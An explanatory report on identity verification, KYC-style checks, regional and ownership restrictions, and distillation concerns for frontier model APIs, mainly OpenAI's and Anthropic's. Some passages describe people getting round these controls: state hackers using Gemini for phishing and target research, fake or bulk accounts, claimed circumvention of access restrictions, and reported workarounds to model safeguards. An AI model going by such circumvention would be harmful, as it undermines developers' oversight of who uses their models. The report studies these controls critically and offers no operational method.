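# Identity verification and regional access restrictions for frontier model APIs

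## How model access is sold and where it can be checked

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their day. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the models on computers they control and sell access. People can use the models through apps like ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses can connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets the software send requests to a model and receive answers. Because the developer controls the computers running the model, it can refuse requests. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without permission.

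Developers now widely restrict who can use their models. They check identity documents and company records, refuse customers in whole countries, exclude firms owned from those countries, and close the accounts of customers who copy a model by training another on its answers. All of these controls depend on the developer having some idea of who is sending the requests. A developer that sells over the internet has only the records produced by sign-up, billing and use, and some of those are far easier to falsify than others.

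### The four parts of a customer check

Banks' "know your customer" (KYC) procedures grew out of efforts to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts this history and proposes similar checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power. A KYC check has four parts. The seller identifies the customer by collecting claims, such as a name, address, company and country. It verifies those claims against evidence the customer does not control, such as a passport or company register. It screens the customer against a set of rules, such as a sanctions list or a list of countries where it does no business. It then monitors the account and links its activity to the customer.

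Later checks depend on earlier ones. Screening against a sanctions list doesn't catch people who give false names. Monitoring can expose an abusive account without revealing its owner, who can then open another.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI models, describes much stricter controls than those on ordinary API access. A defender would apply, and the developer or an outside body would examine the organisation's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of named staff. Each person would then log in with a hardware security key, and could use the riskiest models only from terminals inside a controlled building.

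### From sign-up to answer

OpenAI publishes documentation on nearly every stage of API access, which makes it the easiest developer to follow. The documentation describes the rules but not how often OpenAI catches people breaking them.

The customer first opens an account. OpenAI does not generally ask for a phone number at this point, so it learns an email address, the name the customer types, and the network address of the connection. These details identify the customer only weakly and do not verify who they are. Email addresses are free, and a network address shows where a connection entered the public internet, which may not be where the customer is. The network address still allows a crude first check on location. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from anywhere else.

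OpenAI's API customers work within an organisation, an account unit with its own members, spending and limits. An organisation may be a large company or a single hobbyist. OpenAI asks only some customers to prove who they are, before they can use certain models or features. For business verification, the customer supplies a legal name, an address and, on request, a tax or registration number with official documents, which OpenAI may compare with government records. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, the business review may also include "compliance or risk screening". For identity verification, a person photographs a physical government-issued document and, on request, takes a selfie to match it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, run through an outside company, Persona. Most of the screening happens at this verification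 step.

A customer who passes OpenAI's verification has shown that a genuine document exists, that somebody could present the papers, and, if the review covered a company, that the company exists. That person may be lending their name to someone else, and the check does not show who will write the requests. When OpenAI introduced the procedure, the analyst Avivah Litan made the related point to IT Brew (2025) that it verifies the organisation, not each user. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already had but cannot use the gated models and features.

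Payment adds a different kind of evidence. Under OpenAI's prepaid billing, customers buy credits before using them. A card payment lets the developer rely on the bank's own check of the cardholder, but the developer learns only that the card worked, not whether the cardholder is using the account. OpenAI removes the matching credits when somebody disputes a payment, so a stolen card can come to light, but only after its owner has noticed. In *Safety best practices*, a guide for businesses that build products on its models, OpenAI recommends that they require their users to log in and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

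Next the customer creates an API key, a long string of characters that the customer's software attaches to every request. OpenAI requires a mobile number only for the first key on an account. It refuses landlines, internet telephone numbers and premium numbers because it associates them with fraud and abuse, according to its page *What does phone verification look like?*. The same number can be used for up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. The phone check therefore makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't establish who owns them.

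From this point on, OpenAI identifies the customer by the API key. OpenAI forbids people to share keys, but a key works for anyone who holds it, including a colleague or a thief who found it in published source code. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* lists ways to limit this. Customers can have OpenAI reject requests from network addresses that are not on an approved list, or they can replace long-lived keys with tokens that expire quickly. These measures protect customers against outsiders, but customers have to turn them on, and a customer who wants to share a key has no reason to do so. The request itself does not include the identity that OpenAI checked against a passport when it verified the organisation.

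How much a customer can send depends on its usage tier. OpenAI has three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and moves an organisation up automatically as its total credit purchases pass set thresholds. A higher tier generally allows more requests and more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per minute, but OpenAI decides model access separately. Spending is hard to fake but is weak evidence of identity, since a well-funded organisation trying to copy a model moves up as fast as an honest firm. The limits still help restrict volume, but they apply to organisations and projects rather than individual users, so they work only as long as OpenAI can tell when several organisations are really one.

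A developer first sees what a customer wants when the customer sends a request. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort text by risk, over requests to its models from GPT-5 onward. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly hits the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. The text of a request is fairly reliable evidence of what a customer is asking, because the customer has to ask something close to the real question to get a useful answer, but it is weaker evidence of the customer's purpose. Banks have simpler signals. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, a Cato Institute paper that argues against broad KYC mandates for AI, notes that American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. The Cato Institute finds it unclear how regulators or developers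 would separate especially risky cyber work from routine cyber work.

Often the person typing is a user of the customer's product rather than the customer. OpenAI therefore offers a safety identifier, a string that the customer attaches to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI asks customers to hash the username or email address first, so that it receives a consistent label for each user instead of a name. It recommends the identifier but doesn't require it, and it has to trust customers to assign the labels honestly. Customers have a reason to cooperate, because if OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend the whole organisation unless the identifiers let it suspend only the user concerned.

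The log is the last place where access can be checked. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the protection of its services requires it. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Monitoring depends on such records because some patterns appear only across thousands of requests that each look harmless. OpenAI excludes some approved customers' content from the logs under arrangements called Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention, and those customers take on responsibility for their users' conduct. One variant of Zero Data Retention allows automated safety checks while keeping the retention protections. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks. Even a full log links its contents only to a key and an organisation, so it can identify a person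 only as reliably as the earlier checks did.

### Three routes to the same model

When a customer buys directly from the developer, the developer can observe all of these steps. Many customers instead buy through cloud platforms, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing. Anthropic offers Claude through all three, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure service. These customers typically sign up with the platform, pay it and use its credentials, so the platform holds the best evidence of who they are. The developer can still extend its rules by contract. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's Vertex AI allow them to use Claude only in the countries Anthropic supports and prohibit them from training competing models with it unless Anthropic approves.

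The remaining route runs through a reseller, an intermediary that sells on access bought from a developer, with or without permission. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway through which software can call OpenAI models using a Vercel key, and the gateway can pass a safety identifier along with the request. An unauthorised reseller has good reason not to pass one, and its many users can look like a single customer to the developer. Buyers can't always tell which model they are getting, either. *KBF* (2026) tested whether such services supply the model they advertise by probing for facts at the edge of what each model reliably recalls. It found 7 of 28 "shadow API" endpoints statistically inconsistent with the advertised model, and most of the mismatches were on premium Claude models. The method raised no false alarms in the paper's own controlled trials, though 28 endpoints is a small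 sample of the market.

### Distillation

Much of the recent concern about who is calling an API comes from distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The trainer sends the teacher many prompts, records the answers, and adjusts the student until it responds in much the same way. A trainer who holds the teacher itself can also use the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the token it picks; an outside customer mostly gets text. The method is standard and usually innocent. Developers distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, and they let customers do some distillation too. OpenAI's (2023) business terms allowed customers to train models on its output if those models were mainly for categorising, classifying or organising data, and its services agreement bans the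 use of output for competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". Distilling a model whose owner forbids it, often through disguised accounts, is called adversarial distillation. A single request looks the same in either case, because the difference lies in the owner's permission and in what the customer does with the answers afterwards.

### Company rules and law

That permission comes from a contract. A developer's terms of service are an agreement with the customer that the company writes, can change, and enforces by closing accounts or, less often, by suing. A law also binds people who never agreed to it, and breaking it can bring government fines or prosecution. Most controls on API access are contractual. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models or to resell its services without approval. OpenAI bans training competing models and model extraction (attempts to reconstruct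 a model by querying it), and a copy of its services agreement hosted by the software distributor Carahsoft also forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys. Identity checks, usage tiers and the 30-day log are company choices as well, though Anthropic gives compliance with legal obligations as one reason for its checks, and OpenAI keeps logs longer where the law requires it. The Cato Institute discusses compulsory KYC as something people call for, and expects the calls to become more frequent.

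According to the terms tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms make the customer solely responsible for ensuring that its use complies with sanctions and export controls. This clause assigns responsibility under the contract but does not remove OpenAI's own legal duties as an American company. OpenAI's security rules for subcontractors require them to screen their staff against public lists kept by the US Treasury, Commerce and State departments. For API customers, OpenAI refers only to compliance or risk screening and does not name the lists.

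Country restrictions fall somewhere between the two. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic attributes its own restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". It announced its ownership rule there as a change to its terms and cited no statute that required it. A company can tighten or drop such a rule on its own authority, and its rivals need not copy it. Customers have correspondingly little recourse. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not give further details of a decision.

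Providers introduced the main controls over about two years. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported regions. In April 2025 it introduced organisation verification, which Singh (2025) reported as a way for developers to unlock its most advanced models. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. In 2026 identity checks spread further among ordinary users. Anthropic emailed Claude users on 10 June about a privacy policy, effective 8 July, that provides for identity and age verification, and a week later a developer posted a screenshot of a similar demand in ChatGPT, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported on 22 June that the Claude checks could require government-issued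 ID and in some cases a selfie.

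## The reasons developers give for restricting access

Developers give four reasons for restricting access to their models: to stop harmful use and trace the people behind it, to comply with sanctions and other laws, to keep advanced capabilities away from rival states, and to stop competitors from copying their models. Company announcements tend not to separate these reasons, but a control that serves one can be useless for another. A passport check, for instance, helps trace a criminal but doesn't show who owns a company.

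### Stopping misuse

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 and wrote on a support page that the purpose was "to mitigate unsafe use of AI", IT Brew reported. Anthropic says its identity checks help it "prevent abuse, enforce our usage policies, and comply with legal obligations".

Identity checks help against criminal misuse mostly after the fact. If someone uses a model to plan a crime, the developer has a verified name to ban or give to the police, which may deter some people. Only monitoring can catch the harmful request itself. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that anyone who thinks a "front-door lock" on an API is enough has "a false sense of security". Country blocks and ownership rules barely help, because a fraudster may live in a supported country and have no company.

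Google's experience suggests that monitoring matters most against the most capable attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini in late 2025 to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. One Chinese group posed as a security researcher and had Gemini plan tests of specific American targets' defences. Google disabled the accounts, and it says the hackers' own security mistakes let it disrupt their campaigns more widely. Identity checks would be a weak defence against these groups, because a government can issue its hackers genuine documents. Google had not yet seen the groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI.

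### Obeying the law

Legal obligations, the last item on Anthropic's list, call for controls that establish who the customer is, where they are and who owns them. American sanctions apply to named people and organisations, and the Treasury extends its blocking sanctions to their subsidiaries under its 50 percent rule. Classifying requests doesn't help meet these obligations, because a developer can't serve a sanctioned customer whatever the customer asks.

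The law requires less than the companies' wording might suggest. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department does not currently count answering API requests as supplying a "controlled item". An American developer might still be free to answer a foreign company's requests even if the department put that company on its Entity List, which obliges suppliers to get a licence before sending it controlled goods. A developer that turned away every Chinese-owned firm in June 2026 went well beyond what export controls required.

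The government can also demand much more at short notice. That same month, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the order forced a shutdown after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Because the order was aimed at foreign access in general, limiting access to a list of supported countries would not have been enough to comply.

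### Keeping capabilities from rival states

When Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, it wrote that companies under the control of authoritarian states "face legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or to cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff prefer. OpenAI described a broader rivalry in a 2025 submission to the White House's science office, saying it wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

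Country blocks and ownership rules serve this aim directly. Passport checks don't, because they identify the person who set up the account, not the company's shareholders. Business verification comes closer, but Anthropic tells organisations to have ready only a legal name, an address, a registration number and one person's photo ID. Anthropic would have to trace the owners from those details, and the parent company may be several layers up.

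The national-security argument is that Beijing can compel a Chinese-controlled company to cooperate, that what the company gets from an American model can then reach the armed forces or security services, and that a copy the company builds from the model's outputs may lack the original's safeguards. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Beijing's legal power to compel companies is the easiest part of the argument to establish. CNAS points to China's National Intelligence Law and Cybersecurity Law, both of 2017, which require all organisations to cooperate with the security services. These laws allow Beijing to make demands, but they don't show how often it does, and Anthropic cited no case in which Beijing had obtained Claude's outputs from a customer this way. The American government can compel companies too, and Anthropic says it will disclose verification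 data in response to valid legal process. The argument therefore also depends on China being a military rival of the country where the models are built. It is stronger for some customers than others, since a state gains little by compelling a retailer that uses Claude to write product descriptions but potentially a lot by compelling a firm that builds AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that model outputs reach military users. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a wide array of companies were helping China's army adopt advanced technology, for tasks from designing underwater drones to making combat decisions. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, provides more direct evidence from a review of dozens of Chinese academic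 and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. In one paper, researchers from a People's Liberation Army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported almost no loss of quality. In another, Xidian University researchers working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weak ones by hand, and trained on the result.

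These two papers show that military-linked researchers have trained models on American outputs. They are weak evidence of the danger, because the teacher models were old and summarising code is a modest task. Cheung replies that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments used the models of 2023 and 2024 and show only the minimum of what China can do now. That's fair, but the experiments therefore predate the ownership rule and can't show whether it has helped.

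The rest of Cheung's evidence is weaker. Most of the surveillance and policing projects in the study distil Chinese models, as Cheung acknowledges. The example involving Claude is a text classifier from researchers at the North University of China, who only propose using it to monitor social media. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case of researchers trying to hide copying. Going by its title and Cheung's own note, that paper is about federated learning, in which many parties jointly train one model. The researchers use distillation to slip a hidden flaw past the shared model's defences, a form of tampering that has little to do with copying an American model. Three of the endnotes, including the one for the Claude classifier, also appear to be attached to the wrong papers, so anyone relying on the study should check the originals. Cheung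 concludes that distilling Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

CNAS also reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This supports the argument only to the extent that DeepSeek's abilities came from American models, and outsiders can't measure that precisely. The hackers Google identified are a clearer example of state users getting American outputs, but they used Gemini accounts themselves, and an ownership rule doesn't affect people who don't sign up as a company. Military use also isn't the only reason for distillation in China. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reports on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents, which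 show Beijing encouraging the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

The claim about safeguards is plausible, but the companies have published little evidence for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) predicts that copied models are "unlikely to retain" protections against, for example, helping to make biological weapons, but reports no test of a copied model. In distillation, a student model learns from whatever its trainer collects, and a trainer who wants coding skill will ask for code and has no reason to gather examples of refusals. Although the teacher model still refuses dangerous questions, the student mostly gains general ability, and it will refuse misuse only if its own developer trains it to.

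However, the same would be true of a model trained without copying. Distillation increases the risk by making the unprotected model more capable, so this step depends on how much copying helps. Copiers may also add restrictions of their own. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those topics. The risk is greatest when the developer releases the copy as an open-weight model, because nobody can then withdraw the versions people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

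### Stopping competitors from copying

In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek employees developed "methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", according to the law and policy site Just Security. Google (2026) calls copying through an API "a type of corporate espionage".

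Country blocks alone do little to prevent copying. Google says the attempts to copy Gemini came from private companies and researchers all over the world, so it would still face copying if it refused every customer in China. An ownership rule stops a Chinese rival that applies under its own name but doesn't affect an American one. Limiting request volume and detecting unusual request patterns are better suited to preventing copying, because it takes many requests. Identity checks help indirectly by making it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

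### The commercial motive

Critics suspect that the fourth reason drives the others, because keeping rivals away from a company's outputs protects its revenue, and national security is a more appealing justification. The companies also lobby. When it announced its ownership rule, Anthropic said it continued to advocate "strong export controls". Five months later it argued that people had wrongly taken Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that chip controls were failing, when much of it came from copying Claude and other American models. That claim counters an objection to a policy Anthropic supports, and it rests partly on account records that only Anthropic can inspect. Moonshot, one of the companies it accused, has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model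 development*.

Critics make a more pointed charge of hypocrisy, since developers trained their own models on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptical commentators answered Anthropic's accusations by pointing to complaints about how it gathered its own training data, such as a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg adds that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI asked the Trump administration to apply the American fair-use approach to copyright in AI. A year later, OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of free-riding. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose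 work Cheung summarises, bases a proposal on this criticism. Copyright protects how something is expressed, while distillation takes what a model can do, so Han wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

Developers can reply that distillers agreed to terms that forbid copying and then, according to Anthropic, broke them through thousands of fake accounts, whereas most authors whose books trained a model had no contract with its developer. On this view, the complaint is more about deception than about learning from someone else's work. The argument is reasonably strong for text that developers found on the open web but weak for the books in the lawsuit, where the allegation was also about how the company got the material. Hypocrisy also doesn't show that the security concerns are false, since a developer with a poor record on copyright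 could still be right that a military should not have its model.

The main reply to the charge about revenue is that Anthropic gave some up. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ownership rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Semafor doesn't name the executive or say what period the figure covers. The figure is the company's own estimate, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

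What Anthropic's lost revenue shows about its motives depends on which customers it lost. CNAS, which supports tougher action against distillation, observes that for an American developer the cost of enabling a competitor outweighs the revenue from the competitor's API use. Refusing a Chinese AI company is therefore good business. But the rule also excludes majority Chinese-owned firms that make cars or run shops and were never going to build a rival model. Losing their money buys little protection from competition, so it is better evidence that Anthropic's security concerns are sincere. The public figure for lost revenue doesn't separate the two groups. Security and competition probably both played a part, and Anthropic cited both when it warned of military and intelligence use and of Chinese firms using its models "to compete globally with trusted technology companies".

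### Where the companies differ

Anthropic ties copying most closely to national security. Google treats it as a commercial wrong that typically poses no risk to average users and mainly threatens developers and service providers. Google names no country or company as responsible. But Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Google's report in written congressional testimony that listed Google among the American companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks. OpenAI uses both arguments, complaining of free-riding in a letter to Congress subtitled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

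Developers' practices don't always match these reasons. In 2025, OpenAI justified verification as a safety measure, but it gives no purpose on its current help page, where it explains that advertisers need business verification too. OpenAI also lets customers who fail the check keep their existing access, which makes sense if it wants to guard its newest models but less sense if it has just found those customers to be dangerous.

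Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in 2025, although the laws that can compel Chinese companies dated from 2017. Its own revenue estimate implies that it was still earning substantial sums from Chinese-owned firms that year. Anthropic says these firms were getting around its country restrictions through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI had begun enforcing country blocks in 2024, which Semafor overlooked when it called Anthropic's rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. But Semafor's description suggests that OpenAI and Google had no comparable ownership rule in September 2025, even though Chinese law posed the same risk to all three companies.

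Google has a different conflict of interest because it is also a cloud platform. CNAS notes that Google Cloud, like Amazon and Microsoft, offers its customers open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the three companies Anthropic accused of copying Claude. Hosting these models in an American data centre gives the Chinese developers no new capabilities, so it doesn't undermine the security argument. It is harder to reconcile with calling distillation intellectual property theft, although Google has never said that any of the three copied Gemini.

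## Verifying developers and organisations

OpenAI began checking API customers' identity documents in April 2025, and Anthropic began checking those of Claude users a year later. Both have used the same vendor, Persona, and have since added checks on company records. Many of the gaps in these checks arise because an API account often belongs to an organisation, while a passport identifies only one person.

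### OpenAI's check, step by step

A customer may learn about the check only when a request fails. In *Gpt-images-1 403*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer on tier 5, then the highest usage tier, got an error when calling the image model gpt-image-1. The message linked to a settings page for verifying the organisation and warned that access could take up to 15 minutes after verification. OpenAI reserves the right to ask for verification before a customer uses "certain products, features, models, or programs". Some of these need a business check, some an identity check, and some both. OpenAI also occasionally asks account holders for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

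The customer starts the identity check from the settings page. In 2025, according to a developer's screen-by-screen account in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, OpenAI first required a payment method, even from customers who had already bought credits. It then sent the developer to Persona's site, which required a live camera and did not accept uploaded files.

OpenAI currently requires an original, physical, unexpired identity document that was issued by the government of a supported country and shows a full name, date of birth and portrait. It accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, but not student cards, bank cards, Social Security cards, digital driving licences, scans or screenshots. The ban on scans and screenshots makes sense because someone who has stolen a picture of a passport usually doesn't have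 the passport itself.

According to Persona's explanation, which a developer copied into the same thread, Persona compares the details on the document with official databases and with other information the user has supplied. If OpenAI asks for a selfie, Persona analyses it for "liveness", meaning signs that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph or a recording, and then compares it with the portrait on the document. Without a selfie, the check shows only that somebody has the document in hand.

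To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its registration details and either what it does or how it intends to use the models. In some cases, OpenAI also asks for proof that the person submitting the documents has the authority to do so, which is the only part of the procedure that directly ties a person to a company. An applicant could easily make up the intended use, though OpenAI might be able to compare it with the account's later traffic.

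OpenAI then approves the submission, declines it or asks for more information. Most of the reasons it lists for a refusal are practical problems, such as a blurred photograph, a name that doesn't match the records or a technical fault. Another is that the organisation "does not meet current eligibility requirements", which OpenAI doesn't define on the page. A refused customer keeps its existing access. Approval for one organisation or product doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and some models need a separate review.

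### Which models require it

OpenAI first applied the check to its reasoning models. Developers in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reported that unverified customers on tiers 1 to 3 could not use o3 or o4-mini. Customers on tiers 4 and 5 could use both without verifying, but they didn't receive the running summaries of the models' reasoning. They also reported that no unverified customer could stream o3's answers, meaning receive them word by word as the model wrote them. OpenAI's help text from June 2025, which a user quoted in the thread *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, is broadly consistent with these reports. It listed o3 and o3-pro as available to tiers 4 and 5 "with some exceptions", and to tiers 1 to 3 through verification.

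OpenAI was thus accepting a history of spending as a partial substitute for identity, which is questionable if the aim was to stop misuse. Withholding the reasoning summaries fits the aim of hindering rivals, who could use them to train their own models. OpenAI gave only misuse as its reason, but Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, suggested that the check might also help prevent theft of intellectual property. Singh cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024.

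The image models had no such exemption, as the tier 5 customer discovered. When OpenAI launched gpt-image-1 in the API, it said that "some developers" might have to verify first, and it has kept the requirement for later versions. In August 2026, *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, said they might need to verify their organisation before using GPT Image models, which by then included gpt-image-2.5-sunburst and gpt-image-2.5-flare, "to ensure these models are used responsibly". A separate OpenAI help page sorts models by usage tier and verification status, and says that some access is "subject to organization verification". A user in the thread *Image generation API not enabled on billing-enabled account* found this wording somewhat deceptive, because in practice anyone who wouldn't show ID was refused.

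OpenAI's programmes for sensitive cyber work have their own, stricter vetting. The company said in 2025 that models requiring organisation verification might later become available to everyone.

### How OpenAI tightened the rules

The April 2025 version had a light requirement, a government-issued ID from a supported country. Singh reported, citing OpenAI's support page, that the company accepted IDs from more than 200 countries. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organisations would not be eligible, and said it was worried about a "small minority" of developers who broke its usage policies.

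OpenAI called the result "Verified Organization" status, but the published requirements included nothing about the organisation. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the technology analyst firm Forrester expected developers to have to prove their affiliation with their organisation. The requirements Singh listed included no such proof and amounted to one person presenting one document.

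By August 2026, OpenAI had added business verification and replaced the 90-day wait with a rule that an individual can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who attempts several verifications may lose access.

Forrester guessed in 2025 that one purpose of the check was to tie each developer to a single client organisation, which would make organisations easier to vet. The new limit does this much more firmly. Under the old rule one person could have verified four or five organisations in a year, so somebody who wanted a hundred verified organisations needed at least twenty willing people, and now they need a hundred. The limit is probably the identity check's most useful defence against accounts opened in bulk, and it works even if OpenAI learns nothing else about the people involved.

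The limit also affects honest people, such as freelance developers, who often build software for several clients. In the thread *Unable to reset the verification link*, a forum user complained that even the 90-day rule did not allow for consultants. OpenAI's current page describes no way to move a verification to another organisation when a person changes jobs or sells a company. Business verification may reduce the problem if the client can pass the check with its own documents, but OpenAI decides which of the two checks a given model requires.

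### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic started checking identity documents in April 2026 for what it called "a few use cases". Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described it as the first major AI chatbot company to do so. The procedure is close to OpenAI's, including the ban on scans and digital licences. Anthropic estimated in June that verification usually takes under five minutes.

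Anthropic's instructions covered only individuals in June, but also covered organisations by the end of August. The two companies' instructions are therefore now similar, although Anthropic doesn't mention any proof that the person is authorised to act for the organisation, or any limit on how many accounts one person can verify.

Anthropic has been vaguer than OpenAI about what triggers the check. Its help page mentions "certain capabilities", routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July refers to "certain circumstances" without specifying them, as Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported a narrower account from Anthropic spokesperson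 Michael Aciman. He said that the policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

Aciman's account doesn't quite match Anthropic's help page, which still had the broader wording two months after he spoke. A check that appears when a user tries to open a feature isn't an appeal, so Anthropic most likely uses checks for both. It has not said what share of users it checks, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, and its help page doesn't list the models that require verification, so it is hard to tell how often API customers have to verify their identity.

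Identity verification can enforce regional restrictions as well as confirm a user's name. In June, Anthropic listed reasons it might ban someone after verification, including opening an account from an unsupported location, being under 18 and breaking its terms.

Unlike identity verification, age verification checks only whether a user is old enough and need not establish who they are. Anthropic's privacy policy covers both, and the results Anthropic may record include whether a user's age meets the threshold.

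### Google, xAI and Meta

It is unclear what verification, if any, Google, xAI and Meta require of their API customers. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT did not require the kind of check Anthropic was introducing, but it was comparing chatbots. OpenAI had by then been checking some API customers for a year, so the lack of a check in Gemini is weak evidence that Google's API has none.

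xAI has attracted a lawsuit over faces, but for a different reason. In Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026), a law firm describes a proposed class action of 12 October 2026 which claims that xAI's chatbot Grok scans the faces in photographs that users upload for editing. The suit isn't about identity checks and gives no evidence that xAI runs any.

### What a match proves

If the software works, a successful selfie check shows that a living person resembles the portrait on a document that appears genuine. The model developer gets a name, a date of birth and a country of issue, and can refuse to accept the same person twice.

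The country that issued an identity document is weak evidence of where its holder will use the models, whether or not that country is supported. An engineer with a Canadian passport may live in Shanghai, and a Chinese citizen may work for a hospital in Toronto.

The match also does not show who employs the person, who pays the bills, or who uses the API key afterwards. Business verification partly closes this gap when OpenAI asks for proof of authority, because someone lending their name must then also have company documents. But a newly registered shell company may have accurate documents.

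Verification also becomes less reliable over time, because the person who passed may leave the company a month later while the organisation keeps its verified status. A complaint in the thread *Organization Verification failed after identity verification* suggests that OpenAI sometimes asks an organisation to verify again, though it isn't clear whether that request came from a deliberate policy or a fault.

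The check probably discourages casual abusers most. For a determined organisation with staff or money, the price of each additional account is fairly low.

### Refusals without reasons

A company that had used gpt-image-1 for months as a verified customer complained that its requests began to fail one night and that OpenAI required a new verification, which failed. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's assurance that customers who fail verification can keep their existing access. The assurance may hold for customers who were never verified, but a company that builds a product on a gated model can apparently lose access to the model later.

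Other developers reported being unable to get verified. One user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* failed after taking a bad photo of a licence, then found that every new link OpenAI generated had already expired. Persona's support staff referred another back to OpenAI, whose support chat had not answered for days. In the thread *Organization could not be verified*, one customer was not told why they had been refused or when they could try again, and OpenAI declined a request to use a different government-issued ID. A tier 4 customer in the same thread was still waiting after a month, without access to o3 or the new image model.

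These accounts are unverified, and customers who pass have little reason to post. One who did reported in the thread *New GPT Image Model in the API* that the check took less than a minute and was only slightly more intrusive than showing ID in a shop. The complaints show that certain failures happen, several of them more than once, but not how common they are. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a failure rate on its verification page.

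OpenAI apologised to users of Daybreak, its vetted-access programme for cyber work, for an error that disrupted their access. It told some of them to apply again, but said that reapplying did not guarantee they would regain access.

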